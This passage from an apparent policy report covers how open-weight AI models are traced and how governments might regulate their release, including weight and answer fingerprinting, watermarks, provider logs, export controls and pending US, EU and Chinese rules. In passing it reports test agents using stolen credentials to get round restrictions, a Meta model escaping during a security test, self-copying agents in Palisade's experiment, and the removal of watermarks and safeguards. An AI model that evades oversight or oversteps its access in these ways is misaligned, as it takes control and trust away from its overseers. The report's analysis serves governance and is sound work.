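Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's free program, modelDNA, checks a sample of positions, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up 15 gigabytes. It combines this measure with three others, including the curves. A compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

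Merging leaves traces too, because a merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents. The program looks for the parents' shares, adding up to one, that best reproduce the merged weights. For one merge whose recipe was public, it came within 0.011 of the true shares. Fine-tuning the merged model afterwards makes the evidence much weaker. On a scale where an exact merge scores close to 1, a fine-tuned merge scores about 0.4, and a fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can reach 0.25.

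Pruning, which cuts parts out of a model, makes its source harder to identify. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested models that developers had made by pruning Llama 2, and a direct comparison of weights found almost no similarity to the original. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models respond internally to requests they would refuse. This method worked on fine-tuned, merged and compressed models, but the match was weaker after pruning or distillation.

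A method that ignores the exact position of each weight can compare models of different sizes. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) take the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each block, line up the results layer by layer, and correlate them. On more than 110 pairs of models, this separated unrelated models from models in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, better than earlier methods. But a developer trains each model in a series separately, so a moderately high score may only mean that two models share a design and training method.

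Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the student model never receives the teacher's weights. These tests therefore can't show how much Kimi K3 relied on American models.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

If a suspect model is running behind a website, investigators can't examine its weights, but they can ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a derivative has inherited from the original model. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, as they are when two students sit the same exam.

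The investigator starts with the source model and 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The model answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, to make sure that it prefers a particular answer and not just a particular letter. The investigator keeps questions on which it reliably chooses the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The best 40 become the fingerprint. The suspect model then answers these in all four orders, giving 160 answers, and its score is

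*A*(*S*, *T*) = (1/160) Σ 1[answer of *T* = stored wrong answer of *S*],

where *S* is the source, *T* is the suspect, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its base model on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated Qwen model on ten. With 40 questions chosen at random, the two agreed with the base model on 32 and 21.

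Zhang and colleagues tested 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to falsely match 1% of the unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8% of the related ones. In a separate trial that varied how people deployed the models, for example by adding instructions or search results to the request, it identified 93.5%.

The 87.8% is an average over related models that had been fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled. Only 14 of the 98 pairs involved a merged model and 14 a compressed one, so the average could hide a serious weakness against one kind of change. The test checked whether distilled models still matched their original base, not whether it could identify the stronger model whose answers they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but its questions come from a public collection, so someone could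 train a model to answer them differently.

A developer can get much stronger evidence from its own training records. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so an unrelated model could reflect its order only by chance. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a large sample of training texts, then calculates the correlation between the texts' ranking by probability and their order in training.

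The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was about one in 100 million or less. In three of those six, the fine-tuning that weakened the result also badly damaged the model's general ability. The test also suggested that a model widely used in research had been trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation.

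Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run this test. Developers often keep their data secret because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of one part, such as Wikipedia articles.

If an investigator has only text, such as the posts of a suspected propaganda account, the simpler version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts produce. The other version can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. In small models, this second version stopped working once the operator had fine-tuned the model on an amount of text equal to 1% of the original training data.

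### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before publishing it. For example, it can train the model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a particular random string. If a suspect model gives the same string, the match is practically never a coincidence. But once the developer reveals the question to prove its case, others can train the response out of their copies, or train it into an unrelated model to frame someone. The developer would therefore need several secrets, because it could use each only once.

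Watermarks mark a model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the software slightly favours one half. Ordinary text should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, the standard test statistic is

(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2,

and ordinary text would reach that level less than once in 50,000 tries.

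A provider can watermark a hosted model's output because it runs the software that chooses the tokens. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them with other software and turn the watermark off. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can each make current ones undetectable. Some of these watermarks resist deliberate removal but not distillation or several kinds of change in a row. Casper and colleagues also checked the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, and none mentioned any technique for tracing the model.

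### When most matches are false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false matches when investigators use it to search a large collection for something rare. Suppose they screen two million public models for derivatives of a stolen model, and the test wrongly flags one in every 10,000 unrelated models. They would get about 200 false matches. If the collection contained 50 real derivatives and the test found 45, fewer than one match in five would be correct. In a search for derivatives of Qwen, which has more than 150,000 on Hugging Face, 200 false matches would be a tiny share of the results.

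No test of answers alone has shown an error rate that low. At Stemma's 1% error rate, the same search would give 20,000 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir's program made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, but its true error rate could still be almost 3%. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons of unrelated models without an error. The training-order test avoids this problem because its error rate follows from the shuffling. With a threshold of one in 100 million, it would give an expected 0.02 false matches across two million models, but only a developer that has its training records can use it.

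Comparing a model with many possible parents also produces false matches. If an investigator checks 50 candidates, including two real parents, and accepts a 5% error rate for each comparison, an average of 2.4 of the other 48 will be wrongly identified as parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that controls the error rate for the whole list instead. In a test with two real parents among 50 candidates, the method's lists included both parents 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

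Investigators can narrow the list of candidate models with a test that takes little compute, then apply a different test to those that remain. If the second test wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated models and its errors are independent of the first test's, the 200 false matches fall to two. But the errors may not be independent, because both tests can wrongly match models trained on similar data. Evidence from outside the files, such as a suspect's access to the original weights, helps more. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should be accused or punished based on their test alone.

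### What a provider's logs show

Tests of a model can't identify the person using it. If the model is hosted, its provider may have the person's account, payment details, network addresses and prompts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. One researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu, including genetic changes linked to airborne spread between mammals. Anthropic's filters had blocked the researcher from its more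 capable models, and the company judged that Claude had given only limited help.

The logs could show what the scientists asked, but not why. Someone trying to predict the next pandemic might send the same requests as someone trying to cause it. Anthropic said it couldn't assert that the scientists intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* adds that the company withheld their names because identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but without the names the public has to rely on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

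Users can also hide from a provider. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the request came through an intermediary that used American infrastructure to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the intermediary passed it to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator came back with new identities.

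CBS News notes that Anthropic could make these disclosures partly because it oversees the system its models run on. If the same scientists had run Kimi K3 on their institute's own servers, Moonshot would have had no accounts to ban and no prompts to read. Investigators would have had to learn of the work from another source, such as a colleague, a supplier of laboratory materials or a search of the machines.

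### Anonymous uploads, stolen accounts and borders

Most publishers of powerful models put their names on them, because they want customers and credit. An anonymous uploader is harder to identify. The website may have the uploader's email address, the time of the upload and the network address it came from, but a throwaway email account and a service that hides network addresses can make these records useless. Someone who shares a model over BitTorrent may not need an account. Reporters traced the LLaMA torrent only as far as a user of an anonymous message board.

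Individually marked copies could help find a leaker. Casper and colleagues point out that a watermark can identify a single copy of a model. If Meta had given every approved researcher a copy of LLaMA with its own watermark, the leaked file would have shown whose copy it was. That researcher might still be innocent, since someone could have stolen the file from them. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find and remove the watermarks.

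A provider can identify the wrong person from its logs if an attacker used stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. The hackers stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would at first have looked to the provider as if they came from the company that owned the key.

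Attackers also make mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters member exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, along with several access tokens. In another case, Anthropic linked an espionage campaign to Russia through an operator's language and online handle, the choice of targets, and earlier public reports about a known group. Investigators also used to treat skill as a clue, because only a well-funded team could run a complex campaign. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable clue, since AI lets individuals do work that once took a team. The espionage campaign also used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, which leaves investigators with less recurring code to connect attacks.

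The evidence is often spread across several countries. In Palisade's experiment, an agent and its copies reached four countries in less than three hours. To trace such a chain, police would have to get records from a company in each country, usually through formal requests that can take months, and hosting companies may delete their logs before then. If investigators had a 70% chance of getting usable records from each of the four machines, and the outcomes were independent, they would have a 24% chance of tracing the whole chain.

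### Agent identifiers

Some researchers and companies have proposed giving AI agents identifiers, like number plates on cars. An identifier could name the agent's operator, the model it uses and someone to contact if it causes trouble. The operator would register a public key and the agent would sign its requests with the matching private key, which would make the identifier hard to forge. A website could check the signature and, if the agent misbehaved, report it to the registry or block everything signed with that key.

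Signed requests would help when there is an accident or when operators want others to trust their agents. If OpenAI's test agents had signed their requests in July 2026, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. But those agents were using stolen credentials and looking for ways round their restrictions, so only a system outside their control could have added the signature reliably.

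An operator who intends harm can leave the identifier out, steal someone else's key, or make the agent look like a person using a browser. If the operator runs downloaded weights, no provider can add an identifier. Banks, cloud companies and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, which would make anonymous agents less useful. But these services would have to distinguish agents from people, which could mean asking everyone to prove who they are. Even then, an agent that breaks into a server doesn't need the owner to accept its identifier.

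### How much proof a response needs

The proof a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The US Treasury can generally impose sanctions if it has reason to believe that someone meets the legal criteria, and it can rely on classified evidence. European courts require sanctions to have a solid factual basis. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the act, usually with intent, and the defence can challenge the evidence. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, the United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea within six weeks. It announced charges against a named programmer only in September 2018, and he was out of reach in North Korea.

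Technical tests of a model would contribute little to such a conviction by themselves. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an attack that used one isn't evidence that the attacker was Chinese. Matching an attack to a model is more useful when few people had the model, for example because it was stolen, or when police find the same altered copy on a suspect's computer. Prosecutors would still need to show who was using the computer and, if an AI agent acted on its own, what the operator had told it to do.

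Blaming the wrong party is more serious when a government responds with military force. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but no treaty sets how much proof a government needs first. If a private group carried out the attack, its home country isn't automatically responsible, and the International Court of Justice has required evidence that the state had effective control over the group's operation. Governments may also feel pressure to act before they have good evidence. If a government had mistaken the Hugging Face intrusion for the work of a foreign intelligence service and retaliated in the first week, it would have hit the wrong target.

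Weak attribution makes punishment less of a deterrent, though not equally for everyone. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $100,000 from an attack and considers prison as bad as losing $1 million. If he has a 5% chance of being identified and, once identified, a 50% chance of being convicted, the expected penalty is $25,000. Raising the chance of identification to 30% would make it $150,000, enough to deter someone who weighs the risks this way.

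Repeated attacks give investigators more chances to identify the attacker. If each attack carries an independent 5% chance of identification, someone who carries out 20 has a 64% chance of being identified at least once. Deterrence is easier still against a company that publishes a dangerous model under its own name, because nobody has to trace it. But it works only if the law penalizes the release. Punishment is least likely to deter someone planning a single attack with a biological weapon, who has to avoid detection only once and may not expect to survive. Screening orders for dangerous materials can still stop such an attack, because it doesn't depend on identifying the attacker afterwards.

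## Government controls that act before publication

Punishing a publisher doesn't bring a model back, so a government that wants to prevent an irreversible release has to act before the upload. It can require a licence to send a model abroad, demand tests and reports, or make the developer wait for approval. In June 2026 the United States used export licensing to take two hosted models offline, which shows how strong that power is, but also why it would do little about published weights.

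### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

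Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military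 intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

Mayer Brown cites reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

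The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. They were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could use it too. The department had assessed the risk of diversion, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. OpenAI released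 GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after it began (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The order had taken effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models. If the company had published Fable 5's weights on release day, the same order could only have stopped it from supplying new copies.

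### Whether access is an export

Exporting usually means sending goods, files or technical knowledge across a border. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is also an export, called a "deemed export". Fable 5's users received answers to their questions, but not the weights or source code. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website after the order.

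Mayer Brown also notes that the law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter didn't identify that item. The letter would be easier to defend if it were read as concerning only the models' ability to produce attacks, because working attack code could itself be sensitive technology. But requiring a licence for every use of the model, including help with a school essay, would then look far too broad.

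In its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

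This dispute matters less for open weights, since a foreigner who downloads a model receives the whole file. The obstacle there is an exemption.

### Why the law exempts published material

American export regulations don't cover most unclassified technology or software once someone has published it, meaning made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing. A developer could therefore need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one company in Shanghai, but wouldn't need one to post the same weights publicly.

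The exemption makes sense for most of what it covers. A licence requirement can't keep foreigners from reading a book that is already in libraries. Scientists also need to share results, and a 1985 directive from President Reagan made it national policy to leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Requiring permission to publish also raises constitutional problems. But these reasons grew out of papers and textbooks, whose readers still have to do the work themselves, while people who download published weights can have the model do some of that work.

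Sharing a file privately doesn't count as publishing it in this sense, so Meta hadn't published the first LLaMA weights when it gave them only to approved researchers. The law also makes an exception for some encryption software. A developer that publishes source code for non-standard encryption has to notify BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. A similar duty for model weights would give officials a record of each release, but a notice sent on the day of publication would come too late to stop the release.

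The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first American attempt to control weights, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. The rule would thus have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

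Export controls can still affect open models earlier in the supply chain, for example by limiting a developer's access to chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls work only at the right chokepoints.

### China's Announcement 48

China has come closer than the United States to bringing publication under export control. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. MOFCOM gave private misuse as one of its reasons in answers to reporters. The technology site IT之家 reprinted the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which quotes the ministry as warning that some AI hacking tools could endanger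 China and humanity as a whole if non-state actors obtained them.

The draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

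ChinaTalk (2026) compared these thresholds with existing models. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of that. Only four had more than two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. A developer could avoid the weight threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten condition would be harder to plan around because the draft names no ranking body. It also counts usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance, so a model could need a licence because it ranked among the world's safest.

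The size threshold will probably apply to more models over time. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

But the draft treats open-source releases leniently. It excludes AI technology that is already public, and it offers automatic licensing for new open-source releases of restricted technology. MOFCOM describes this as permission to export almost as soon as the developer applies. The developer of a model like Kimi K3 might therefore need to do little more than file an application.

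Akin's account mentions automatic licensing only for restricted technologies, so developers of banned technologies could not rely on it. The banned group includes AI systems that write and disguise malicious code for attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". These bans are the part of the draft most likely to stop a publication outright. But even an automatic licence would give officials advance notice and a procedure they could later make stricter.

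China's draft also differs from Lutnick's order on what counts as an export. The draft would control the movement of a model's weights, whereas Lutnick's order controlled use and the American regulations do not cover published weights. MOFCOM says the Chinese controls do not cover letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. They would cover installing the model on machines abroad, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

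One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must also register exports that were already under way on that date. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

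DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered within about a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies did not immediately comment. If the account is right, registration caused them little delay. But the account is a friendly source, and its post was meant to reassure people that Chinese AI companies could carry on as usual.

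The consultation had not produced a final list by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated two days later, still describes a proposal. Companies can't rely on the lenient treatment of open source either. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns them not to treat the draft's exemptions as already in force.

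This uncertainty gives developers a reason to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a model whose weights are public before the rule becomes final would escape it. During the consultation, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is built on the 2.8 trillion weights of K3. A government that announces a control long before enforcing it may therefore bring forward some of the releases it wants to examine.

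### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded this, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, which can happen before training ends.

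The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, although the Commission can take action later. A company can therefore judge a model safe and publish its weights, and the Commission might disagree only after people have downloaded copies.

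The Act exempts developers of open models from the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design, under a licence that lets anyone freely use, change and share the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the weights are open or closed.

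Some of those duties don't suit published weights. Protecting a file against theft is pointless once anyone can download it, and a developer can't see most incidents on other people's machines. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges the problem. Özcan and colleagues say it encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on their models.

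The Act also has little effect on people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone can remove a model's refusals in minutes on a few chips, so the person who makes the dangerous version will usually use far less than this. The original developer has to anticipate such changes in its assessment, which is useful only if it includes fine-tuning attacks.

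### Voluntary review and state laws

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed a much softer executive order. It told agencies to create a voluntary scheme under which a developer could give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

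The scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If open models are exempt, version 1.2 would get less scrutiny than a closed model, even though Meta couldn't reverse its release.

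Reviewers can assess an open model without relying on its safeguards. They can fine-tune it as an attacker would, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss, and judge whether the altered version is too dangerous to publish. Other critics consider review of open models pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approve, and such testing answers them better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. His reply is true, but a provider can repair a hosted model and ban the user.

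Testers also need some authority to act on their results. American and British government testers published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no authority to delay the release. In September the heads of the leading American AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

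State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law applies to open weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. It gives no official the power to stop a release. It also doesn't cover developers that train a dangerous model with less computing power. According to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no Chinese developer has yet trained a model above the threshold.

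New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### Bills that would let government block a release

Several proposals in Congress would let federal officials act before a model is published, which most existing laws do not allow. None has become law. The table describes how each would work before a release and the main difficulty it would face with published weights.

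| Proposal | Power before release | Difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department must approve each advanced model | The regulator has to judge what altered copies could do, as well as the original |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) and SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones | A block works only if it comes before the upload |
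| American AI Security Act (Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | The NSA reviews a model for 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension | The developer may go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to halt a model | The rules cover only the largest developers, and the danger must be near-term |

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing system and FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three bills that would create a new regulator. For open weights, requiring approval in advance is safer than giving officials a power to intervene. If an official has to notice a problem and issue a block, a one-day delay can make the block useless. Under licensing, the weights stay private during a delay, though the delay hurts the developer and people waiting for the model.

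Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. A review deadline stops officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. The deadline carries limited risk for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it if the review later finds a problem. If the NSA missed the deadline for an open-weight model, however, the model could be permanently released before the review was finished. Congress could address this by requiring a court order to extend the review of an open model.

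The schedule would also change how companies launch models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. To finish a 60-day review before publication, it would have had to give reviewers access by late May, about seven weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for government action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model. The framework behind the draft covers a developer only if it builds very large models and has either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI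 research budget above $1 billion.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The criticism is especially strong for open weights. A published model may become dangerous only after someone fine-tunes it months later, so a near-term risk is hard to prove on release day. A company too small to be covered by the rules can also still publish a model for everyone. By 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had outlined stricter legislation that would include independent safety tests and let the government block models that officials consider unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

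Other proposals are less developed. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators worked in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require federal approval for high-risk systems and a public charter for every AI company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". This matters for open models because a volunteer group that publishes a fine-tuned version may not be a company in the ordinary sense.

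Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", an order or licence requirement that blocks publication in advance.

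The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one that the licence rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It ruled this way because officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no effective way to appeal to a court.

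*Bernstein* supports open weights less than people often suppose. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also based its reasoning on source code, which cryptographers read and write to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way, and training software rather than a person set their values.

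However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is part of how scientists share results. A court could accept that weights are speech and still allow some regulation of what they do. In 2001, another federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that the code was speech but found that the ban targeted the program's function, not any idea the code expressed.

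Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the government had to go to court and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it, and the court had to rule promptly.

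Lutnick's order would have done badly by these standards. It came without warning, applied "until further notice" and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed deadline, and Anthropic's draft puts the decision before a judge. A law could combine the two by giving officials a limited time to test a model, then requiring them to allow the release or persuade a court to stop it.

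Under such a system, the government would have a harder task with open weights than with a film, because officials would have to show a court what a model could do after people had altered it. Some of the evidence might also be too dangerous to discuss in public. Judges can hear such evidence in private, but the developer needs to see enough of it to respond.

A restraint on one publisher can fail if another publishes the same information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the *Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. About six months later other publications printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

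### When only one country restrains its developers

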